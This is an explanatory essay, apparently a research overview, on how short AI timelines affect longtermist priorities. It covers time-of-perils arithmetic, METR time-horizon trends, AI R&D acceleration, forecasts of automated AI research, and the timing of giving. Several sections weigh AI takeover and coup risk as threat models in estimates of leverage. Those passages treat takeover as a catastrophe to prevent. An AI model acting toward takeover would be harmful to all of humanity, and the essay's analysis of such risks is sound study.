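The longer the danger lasts, the less saving humanity this century achieves, because humanity must still survive the remaining dangerous centuries. At a risk of 20% per century, the chance of surviving nine more centuries is 13%, and for 49 more it is about one in 56,000. The table uses the formula from *High risk, low reward* to show the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period.

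| Risk per century after the danger ends | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (it never ends) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

The stakes are astronomical only if the risk falls soon and stays very low. The paper compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. The first is in danger for a weekend and is likely to have a long and happy life after that, so it makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving. The second, who is in danger for a year, will almost certainly die whatever they do and would do better to enjoy the time left.

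A short time of perils therefore makes the longtermist case stronger as well as more urgent. A time of perils lasting for Parfit's "next few centuries" would weaken it. If the danger lasts four centuries, with a 20% risk in each, humanity would have only about a 50% chance of reaching safety after surviving this century.

Longtermists need not be sure that the danger will end. Suppose the risk is one in six this century, and there is a 1% chance that it then falls to one in a million per century. Because of that 1% chance, removing this century's risk would add more than 1,600 centuries to humanity's expected future. In 2022, Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false", and a longtermist could agree with him and still think the stakes enormous. But this argument gets weaker as the probability shrinks, because few people would let a one in a billion chance of a vast reward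 decide what they do.

Thorstad's model also bears on the base-rate argument. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity's chance of surviving a hundred centuries would be about one in 80 million. So anyone who accepts Ord's estimate and still expects a vast future has to believe that the risk will fall early. The people alive before it fell would then be unusual, since they could have lost everything that followed. On this reading, the base-rate argument is a reason to doubt that the risk is as high as Ord says.

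### Whether the danger will end

The high estimates of present risk are based on the dangers of new technology, and future technology will probably be more powerful. Anyone who expects the risk to fall therefore needs some further reason, and *High risk, low reward* examines three such reasons.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Ord compares it to a young person who may still learn patience, prudence and unity. The paper argues that neither writer explains why this should happen soon or how it would reduce the risk enough. Unity, for example, would lead governments to care about everyone instead of only their own citizens. For the government of a country with a twentieth of the world's people, that would make preventing extinction at most twenty times as important, but the risk has to fall by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

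Leopold Aschenbrenner offered an economic argument in 2020. In his model, people divide their work between producing goods and making the world safer. As they grow richer, extra goods add less to their welfare and they have more to lose, so it becomes best to put more and more of their work into safety. The risk may rise for some centuries, but then it falls exponentially towards zero. The paper considers this among the best arguments available but raises two main doubts. First, the danger in the model comes from consumption, while the dangers that worry Ord come mostly from technology. Safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect one towards it. Second, the model assumes that societies choose the best policy, although each country bears the full cost of its own safety work and gets only part of the benefit. Even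 if Aschenbrenner is right, several more centuries of danger would leave the stakes well below the figures in the table's first column.

Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but natural risks are such a small part of Ord's estimate of total risk that removing them would hardly change it. A superintelligence that had taken over the Earth could easily take over a colony on Mars too, and terrorists who could kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen could probably get it to Mars. Distances of many light years might protect people from these threats, but spreading that far would take millennia.

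People who expect a short window do so mainly because AI may end the danger, a possibility the paper sets aside in a footnote. Part of the risk should fall without further effort once AI has arrived safely, because AI takeover is mainly a risk of the transition. On Ord's figures, the risk without AI is still about 7% per century, mostly from engineered pandemics and dangers he groups as unforeseen or less specific. If that 7% continued, removing all of this century's risk would be worth little more than two centuries.

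For the stakes to be astronomical, AI would have to reduce the other risks as well. It might design defences against new pathogens, or help a government or an alliance find and stop anyone building a weapon of mass destruction. Those protections would have to be close to permanent to keep the risk low for thousands of centuries. Hanson's warning about strong central powers would then apply, and the event that ended the time of perils might also close the window for changing humanity's values.

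## What measurements and forecasts say about the pace

How soon the window might close depends largely on how fast AI is improving. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that an AI system completes half the time. It measures something narrower than AI's ability to replace knowledge workers, but Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how often people share the chart of rising horizons to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of them.

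### What a time horizon measures

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then try each task six times. For each agent, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a person needs. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

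A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third and always failed another third.

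When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it estimated that horizons had been doubling about every seven months, a figure MacAskill and Moorhouse cited the same month. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. They found that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

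| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 6.1 months | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | 4.4 months | 6.5-fold |
| METR's estimate of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The two middle rows come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025). A rough check supports the last row. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, so reaching 27 hours took 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. If the true horizon is twice the 27-hour figure, the doubling time is 3.5 months.

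A month of work is about 167 hours, or 2.6 doublings from a horizon of 27 hours. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, then in about nine and a half months, around September 2027, AI will be able to complete half of tasks that long. A year of work is about 2,000 hours, or 6.2 doublings from 27 hours, and AI would reach that horizon in autumn 2028. At the old doubling time of seven months, the dates would be mid-2028 and mid-2030.

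### How far to trust the trend

METR has few long tasks to test with. In January 2026, it raised its number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). In a March 2026 note, METR counted about 230 tasks in all, none over 30 hours, and said its estimates were often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The uncertainty was larger for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which METR estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66.

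Errors of this size affect an extrapolation less than they seem to. If today's true horizon were half or double the estimate, the projected date for month-long tasks would shift by one doubling time, or 3.6 months. An error in the doubling time matters more because its effect on the date grows with each doubling.

The doubling time looks fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for the uncertainty in how long people take, including failed attempts and tasks that nobody completed. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. The check could not rule out that METR's stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, in which case the doubling time could be wrong as well.

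However, the same proportional increase in time horizon is harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take a person half an hour turned out to be only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the early growth may therefore have been easier to achieve. But the best models had passed the 30-minute mark by early 2025, so this easier range cannot explain why growth has been faster since.

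A likelier explanation is reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts many problems and learns from its successes. It works best when a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautioned that progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to check.

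This kind of boost could run out. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable part of companies' computing budgets. Horizons were then growing about tenfold a year. METR's November estimate showed about the same rate, so the slowdown had not come by then, but the prediction also covers 2027.

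### Real work is harder

METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring and need no background knowledge, whereas most real work depends on earlier conversations or familiarity with a particular project. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer, since someone who already knew the project might need much less time. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results look substantially worse when a person judges the whole piece of work than when an automatic test scores it.

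METR's November update included some tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. At Epoch AI, Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

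AI companies have begun to publish figures from their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of inference coding (writing the software that runs a model after training).

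A 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks implies a horizon of somewhat under three hours for this work, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The gap is wider when agents must succeed 80% of the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) reports that, for matched models, 80% horizons estimated from METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. His figures imply that OpenAI's agents were 80% reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about nine.

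The METR side of Naam's comparison is extrapolated from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 80% standard may also be too strict. If a quarter of researchers' requests are impossible or too vague, no system could reach 80% at any task length.

Even if the gap is real, it may not add much time. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, so if horizons on real work grew as fast as METR's, they would reach any given length only 18 months after METR's do. Naam's more important claim is that they are growing more slowly. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend. But this evidence covers only four months at one company, and OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October.

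### How much AI speeds up its own development

A longer time horizon would shorten the window most if it let AI speed up AI research. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal data and staff to study this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that since October 2025, capabilities have advanced about twice as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

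Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. He also reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

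METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment that gives more direct evidence about individual researchers. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means adapting an existing model by training it further. METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with a single task that has an obvious score, and it compared two AI models with each other rather than with unaided work. A company's research also includes many tasks that the newer model may not speed up at all.

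Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

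An executive's remark is weaker evidence than a capability index, but the two accounts may not conflict. AI can contribute a lot to progress without making it faster than before if other sources of progress are declining. Google and Anthropic may also be at different stages. The twofold figure describes one company, not the whole industry.

The amount of code AI writes is weak evidence about the pace of progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a study, covered by Ars Technica, in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review it all. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, but thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research.

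### Proofs, laboratories and productivity

Progress is most striking in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A day later the proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, followed in November and was also produced with AI.

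Laboratory results are much less dramatic. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks resembling steps in producing a virus, with or without help from AI models. Only 5.2% of the novices with AI completed the core set of tasks, against 6.6% of those with just the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. So few people finished the core set in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

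The contrast with mathematics arises partly because the novices in the trial used models more than a year older than those behind the proofs, and partly because the trial measured how much AI helps beginners, not what it can do for experts. But some of the difference will remain even with better models, because a computer can check a proof quickly, while cells take days to grow and handling them takes practice.

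Most scientists still use AI for modest purposes. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's use. In a survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but everyone surveyed had signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers.

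American productivity statistics for 2025 show at most a modest acceleration. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, several times the average of the 2010s, but a single quarter is weak evidence. Output per hour also jumped in the spring of 2020, because the pandemic had put many low-paid people out of work. Even sustained growth of 3% a year would only match the rate during the computer and internet boom around 2000. A technology explosion would also take time to show up in these statistics, as electrification did.

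### Forecasts and their record

Forecasters disagree about what all this implies. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. In results published in November 2025, the panel gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks, and a 28% chance to a slow scenario, in which AI remains a useful assistant. The panel answered before nearly all the evidence from 2026 was available.

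The institute's earlier forecasts underestimated how fast AI would progress. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk depend partly on how soon they expect advanced AI, so the error counts against those estimates, though one contest shows little about the chance of a catastrophe.

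Some of the AI Futures Project's forecasts have been too fast and others too slow. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI automates all coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, which they later revised to about 75%. The scenario had AI scoring 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion.

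In April 2026, the AI Futures Project brought forward its dates for the automated coder, partly because the time horizons METR measures were growing faster than the project had estimated. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo had also lowered his requirement for an automated coder, from completing three-year tasks 80% of the time to completing one-year tasks that often.

A weakness of any forecast based on time horizons is that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite horizon does, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In August they therefore switched to extrapolating how much AI speeds up software engineers.

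Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, meaning AI that a company would choose, with no human researchers, over a team of the best human researchers with no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. At the start of the year, Lifland's median for the automated coder alone was mid-2032.

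Their biggest reason is METR's assessment of Anthropic. They interpret it to mean that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In August, even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher will arrive:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
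| Their full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July to September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because most rely on recent data about AI companies, much of it from Anthropic. If the true acceleration is 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, and AI causes 80% of it, then AI is speeding up progress only about 1.2-fold. That would be close to what Greenblatt had expected for this year, according to Mowshowitz, and would remove the main reason for the sudden move to 2027.

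Corrections to forecasts can also overshoot. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this already felt much too conservative. METR's November figure was 27 hours. The newer tasks are different, so the comparison is loose, but her original forecast now looks better than her correction.

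Given this record, forecasts are not reliable to within a year or two. It could easily be wrong to predict that AI research will stop needing people in 2027, or to plan on it still needing them in 2032.

### Signs of an explosion

Early automation of AI research would not guarantee a technology explosion. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers METR's assessment strong evidence that full automation is near, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating.

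He considers each step of the feedback loop in turn. In the first step, better models have added much more research labour than he expected. In the second, more labour should produce more research, but limited computing power could prevent this. He thinks a twofold speed-up without an obvious bottleneck rules out the most pessimistic views, though the bottleneck could still appear later. In the last step, more research should produce better models. Some of the recent acceleration may have come from reinforcement learning making progress easier, which might not last.

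Growth is explosive in this sense only if its doubling time keeps shrinking, so fast exponential growth does not qualify. The doubling time has roughly halved since METR's first estimate, but that could be a one-time effect of reinforcement learning.

| What to watch | If an explosion is coming | If progress is fast but ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of AI capabilities | Keeps shrinking | Stays about the same or lengthens |
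| Progress when computing power grows more slowly | Still accelerates | Slows down too |
| Choosing research directions and designing evaluations | AI soon matches good researchers | AI remains well behind |
| Speed-up at AI companies | Passes twofold at several of them | Levels off, or stays at one company |
| Work outside software and mathematics | Laboratories and engineering speed up too | Gains remain small |

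The evidence so far is mixed. The shorter doubling time and the speed-up at Anthropic fit the middle column, while METR's judgement tasks, Google's steady index and the modest gains in most sciences fit the right-hand column. The test based on computing power is the most informative but the hardest to run, because AI companies are still adding computing power quickly. Slow gains in other sciences would be the least reassuring sign, since AI could transform AI research well before biology.

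Time horizons will become less useful as a warning, because testing them requires people to spend weeks or months on each task. The companies have better evidence and decide how much of it to publish. Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR assessment.

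## Whether a short window means acting at once

Someone who expects the window to close in ten years still has to decide what to do in each of those years. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked when an hour of work does the most good and found that it depends on the kind of work.

Ord gives one main reason for leaving work until later, which he calls nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell how likely it is or how to prevent it. Someone might spend ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe and then learn that another risk was larger, that regulation mattered more than research, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. He thought it quite plausible that research on a specific risk in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

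Other work gains from an early start. If a movement is putting its effort into the wrong things, it wastes less by changing direction sooner. Skills learned early are useful for longer. Recruits bring in more recruits, and Ord thought an hour spent recruiting early could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Recruits can also move to whichever danger turns out to matter most, so it is less of a problem that no one can yet foresee which one that will be.

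He was least sure about what he calls serial depth. Deep research may have stages that must be done in order, just as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. If so, some of the research has to begin early, but the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

In 2014, Ord concluded that people worried about existential risk should spend the next decade mostly on setting direction and building capacity, and do most research on specific risks after that. In a survey he cited, AI experts' median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040. That decade has ended and many forecasts are now much closer, so the same reasoning gives more support to direct work. Capacity building has less time to compound, since a movement growing by 15% a year quadruples in ten years but grows by only a third in two.

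Owen Cotton-Barratt regards most longtermist spending as investment, because it pays for research, training, books and recruitment that should bring in more people and money later. A patient longtermist can therefore have good reason to give now, if the best projects grow faster than the stock market, while an urgent one can have good reason to keep some cash for a crisis. Cotton-Barratt tentatively favoured giving at the margin on both views, but was slightly more sympathetic to saving on the urgent one. Whether someone is patient or urgent has more effect on what they fund than on whether they give now. A patient longtermist might fund voting reform that pays off in sixty years, and an urgent one might fund defences against a particular risk.

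### How fast to spend

Dickens (2021), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, built a model to check the intuition that short timelines call for faster spending. In the model, all donors act as one, start with a fixed fund, and don't know when AGI will arrive or how much safety research will be enough. If they have paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives, it is friendly and they can spend whatever money is left. If not, everyone dies. Spending early protects against an early arrival, while investing pays for more research in total and leaves more money at the end.

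If the median arrival date for AGI is ten years away, donors in the model should spend 5% of the fund each year for the first decade, and 1–2% a year after that if AGI still hasn't come. If the median is 2050, which was about thirty years away at the time, spending should peak at 3% a year. If the median is a hundred years away, donors should spend nothing for the first 50 years and about 1% a year afterwards.

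The intuition is right in this model, but 5% a year is slow enough that a fund earning 5% would stay about the same size. The rate is so low partly because the model values the money donors have left after friendly AGI arrives. William Kiely objected in a comment that a good outcome would be worth so much that leftover money would barely matter, so donors should just make that outcome as likely as possible. An earlier version of the model had that goal, and under it donors would spend a much larger share of the fund each decade, and under some conditions all of it at once. Both versions support spending faster when timelines are shorter, but the 5% figure depends on a questionable choice about what leftover money is worth.

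Dickens lists other simplifications. The model assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale, and that donors decide how much to spend only once a decade. The second assumption makes the model little help to anyone who expects a window of a few years, because it treats the first and ninth years of a decade as the same.

Dickens also applied the model to labour, though he was not sure he had done so correctly. He supposed that the available researchers were 1% of the number probably needed, that work on building capacity had a return of 20% a year, and that the median date for AGI was 2050. Under these assumptions, the best plan in the model was to build capacity and do no direct research until 2050. This is a more extreme version of Ord's advice, and following it would mean an even chance that AGI arrives before the research begins.

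### Probability and leverage

Donors and researchers can also ask which timeline to prepare for. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, distinguishes a timeline's probability from its leverage, which is the expected impact of a given strategy if that timeline turns out to be correct. The value of preparing for a timeline is its probability multiplied by its leverage.

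Some people argue that short timelines have more leverage because fewer people will have worked on the problem and the risk of AI takeover is higher. MacAskill and Taylor agree with both points but think the argument leaves something out. Preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better. They therefore define two kinds of impact:

takeover impact = reduction in the chance of takeover × value of the future without takeover

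trajectory impact = improvement in the future without takeover × chance of avoiding takeover

They compare three cases, in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. To estimate the value of the future in each case, they assume that almost all of that value depends on reaching a near-best future, and that this requires four things to go right. The table gives their separate guesses, with Taylor's first. For each chance, they assume that AI has not taken over and that everything in the rows above has gone well.

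| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Empowering people with good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of moral reflection or of bargaining between values | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
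| Value of the future (the product, as published) | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

For 2027, Taylor gives China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive lead, and a 50% chance that fewer than twenty people would then control nearly everything. He gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining such a lead, and a 22% risk of a coup if it does. The total risk is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24%. A later date gives the United States a slower takeoff and more time to prepare, so the coup risk falls to 10% in 2035 and 7% in 2045. But China's chance of leading rises to 30% and then 50%. The total risk is lowest in 2035, when a coup is less likely than in 2027 and China is less likely to lead than in 2045.

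MacAskill's values for the future are far below Taylor's, mainly because he sets a higher standard for good enough values. For choosing a timeline, only the ratios matter. The future is worth 29% more in 2035 than in 2027 on Taylor's figures and 54% more on MacAskill's, which the note rounds to 30–50%. (Taylor's four chances for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, but 2035 still comes out well ahead.)

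The two researchers describe some of the inputs to these ratios as "illegible guesses" and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 ahead. They consider the method more important than the numbers. They had initially expected longer timelines to lead to better futures, and had not fully appreciated how much China's growing chance of leading would count against longer timelines.

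An invented example shows how probability and leverage combine. Suppose a researcher could remove three units of takeover risk if AI research is automated by 2027, when few others are ready to help, but only 1.5 units if it is automated by 2035. The values of the future are relative to the 2027 case and are round numbers close to those in the note.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover risk the researcher can remove | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
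| Value of the future without takeover | 1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Leverage | 3 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Probability of the timeline | 25% | 45% | 30% |
| Probability × leverage | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.12 |

The 2027 case has the most leverage, but the researcher should prepare mainly for 2035 because it is much more likely. If the probabilities were 50%, 35% and 15%, the totals would be 1.5, 0.74 and 0.06, and the researcher should concentrate on 2027. Preparing for 2027 becomes the better choice once it is more than 70% as likely as 2035. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts is well past that point.

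### Different advice for researchers and funders

MacAskill and Taylor advise researchers and policymakers who already know the field to focus on short timelines when they work on preventing takeover. These people can start today. If AI research is automated by 2027, there will be little time to train anyone else, so skilled people will be scarcer than money.

Funders, by contrast, can do more with a longer timeline. It is hard to find projects that can usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars within a year or two, but with more time organisations can grow and train staff. A longer timeline probably also means a slower takeoff, with a period in which funders could pay for large numbers of human-level AI researchers that remain under control. Suppose a funder could remove one unit of takeover risk in 2027 but two in 2035. Using the same values for the future as before, the funder's leverage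 is 1 in 2027 and 2.8 in 2035, so it should prepare for 2035 unless 2027 is at least 2.8 times as likely as 2035.

More time also lets a movement grow. MacAskill and Taylor put the historical growth of effective altruism at 10–25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by two to six. But governments and other donors would also have longer to notice the danger, so each extra researcher or dollar might make less difference.

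Some strategies suit only short timelines or only long ones. Outreach to high-school students does little if AI research is automated next year. Supporting candidates for state office is useful when they later reach national office. Building a community of AI safety researchers in China takes years and matters most on the longer timelines in which China may lead. Detailed plans for using existing safety techniques are most valuable if there is no time to invent better ones.

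For people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend preparing for 2045. Such improvements are wasted if AI takes over, and they think takeover is less likely on longer timelines. This is their weakest recommendation. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 70% in 2027, even a 100% chance in 2045 would raise leverage by only 43%, which is not enough to make up for 2045 being half as likely. They are also unsure whether people could do more to improve the future by then. Longtermists now have close ties to the leading AI companies, and would probably have less influence if a government or Chinese companies were in charge.

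The note dates from January 2026, when the end of 2027 was almost two years away. It is now about one year away, so new research has less time to affect the outcome. If the shortest timeline is right, some direct work may already have less leverage than it did then.

Few people have to plan around a single date. Ord's *Broad Timelines* recommends hedging by giving early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify, because people are least prepared for it. He thinks governments hedge far too little. A minister who hears that experts disagree may pick the date that suits him. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside his town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for the experts to agree doesn't work, because they probably won't agree until the events are already happening.

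But in the same essay for Forethought, Ord suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging and are betting that advanced AI will arrive early. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. Seventeen years later it had more than 10,000 members, but almost any short-term project would have looked better if judged over three years.

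Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* suggests forecasting when people will make the most important decisions about AI, instead of when AI will reach some level of ability. This would suit planners better, because a law that governs AI companies during takeoff may depend on a vote years earlier, and someone who hopes to influence that vote needs to know its date more than the date of superintelligence.

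### Saving money for the intelligence explosion

MacAskill advises large donors to wait for the intelligence explosion. In a podcast episode with Davidson, published by Forethought, he argues that donors who take transformative AI seriously could plausibly multiply their money by 10 to 100 before then, because markets have not priced in its effects. He assumes that money will keep its value when advanced AI arrives, contrary to most of the case for short-term spending.

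He also expects donations to achieve more in the future. Charities struggle to expand today because good staff are hard to find and train. If AI could fully replace human workers, a donor could fund thousands of AI researchers at once to work on defences against pathogens, computer security or neglected areas of philosophy. Large institutions would be slow to adapt, so donors who moved faster would find what the episode calls "crazy philanthropic bargains".

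Carol N (2026) replies to MacAskill in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, written for Manifund, a charity funding platform. According to the post, MacAskill suggested in a draft that a large donor might give 5% of their present philanthropic budget by the end of 2029. Carol N thinks 30–50% would be better.

The first objection is that other donors' money will grow too. Many people with shares in companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give but can't yet sell. Suppose a donor could give $1 billion this year and provide half of all the funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold, they will have $10 billion to give. But the $100 billion a year that others are waiting to give will also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion, so the donor will provide only about 1% of the total.

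In this example, the return on investment doesn't change the donor's share of the total, because everyone earns it. The share falls because so many new donors arrive. The objection depends on whether the new donors give $100 billion a year, and on whether a donor's impact depends on their share. Impact might not depend on share if AI workers let charities use a trillion dollars as effectively as a billion.

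The second objection is that organisations take time to grow, whatever their budget. They have to learn what works and earn other people's trust, and donors need practice at giving away large sums. Money given now therefore creates better opportunities for later. MacAskill partly agrees. He thinks the best option will often be spending that prepares donors to give more effectively at the crucial time, and he already sees opportunities worth perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He also worries that his whole argument may fail if expanding philanthropy depends on lessons that people must learn one after another. Carol N thinks most ordinary giving already prepares donors to give more effectively later.

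Carol N also objects to relying on AI to spend the money, because people may have lost much of their influence over events by the time AI can run a foundation by itself. A comment under Carol N's post quotes a harsher reply from Mowshowitz. He thinks that by the time MacAskill would spend the money, humanity will either have lost already or be doing so well that funding is plentiful. He also thinks that investing in AI in the meantime may bring the danger sooner.

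A commenter on Manifund questions the returns, arguing that if investors could be sure AI shares would soar, more of them would already have bought. Another replies that AI shares and funds have done far better than the market in the last couple of years.

Suppose the money does grow tenfold, but there is a 30% chance that a takeover or some other disaster makes it useless. The expected sum is still seven times the original, so waiting is better unless a dollar during the explosion does less than a seventh as much good as one does now. That could easily be true of work to prevent the disaster, which has to succeed before the money becomes available, but it is less likely for work on how to govern a world that has survived. Carol N traces the disagreement to this difference. MacAskill thinks surviving futures vary so much in value that improving them matters more than making survival more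 likely, while Mowshowitz is mainly concerned with survival.

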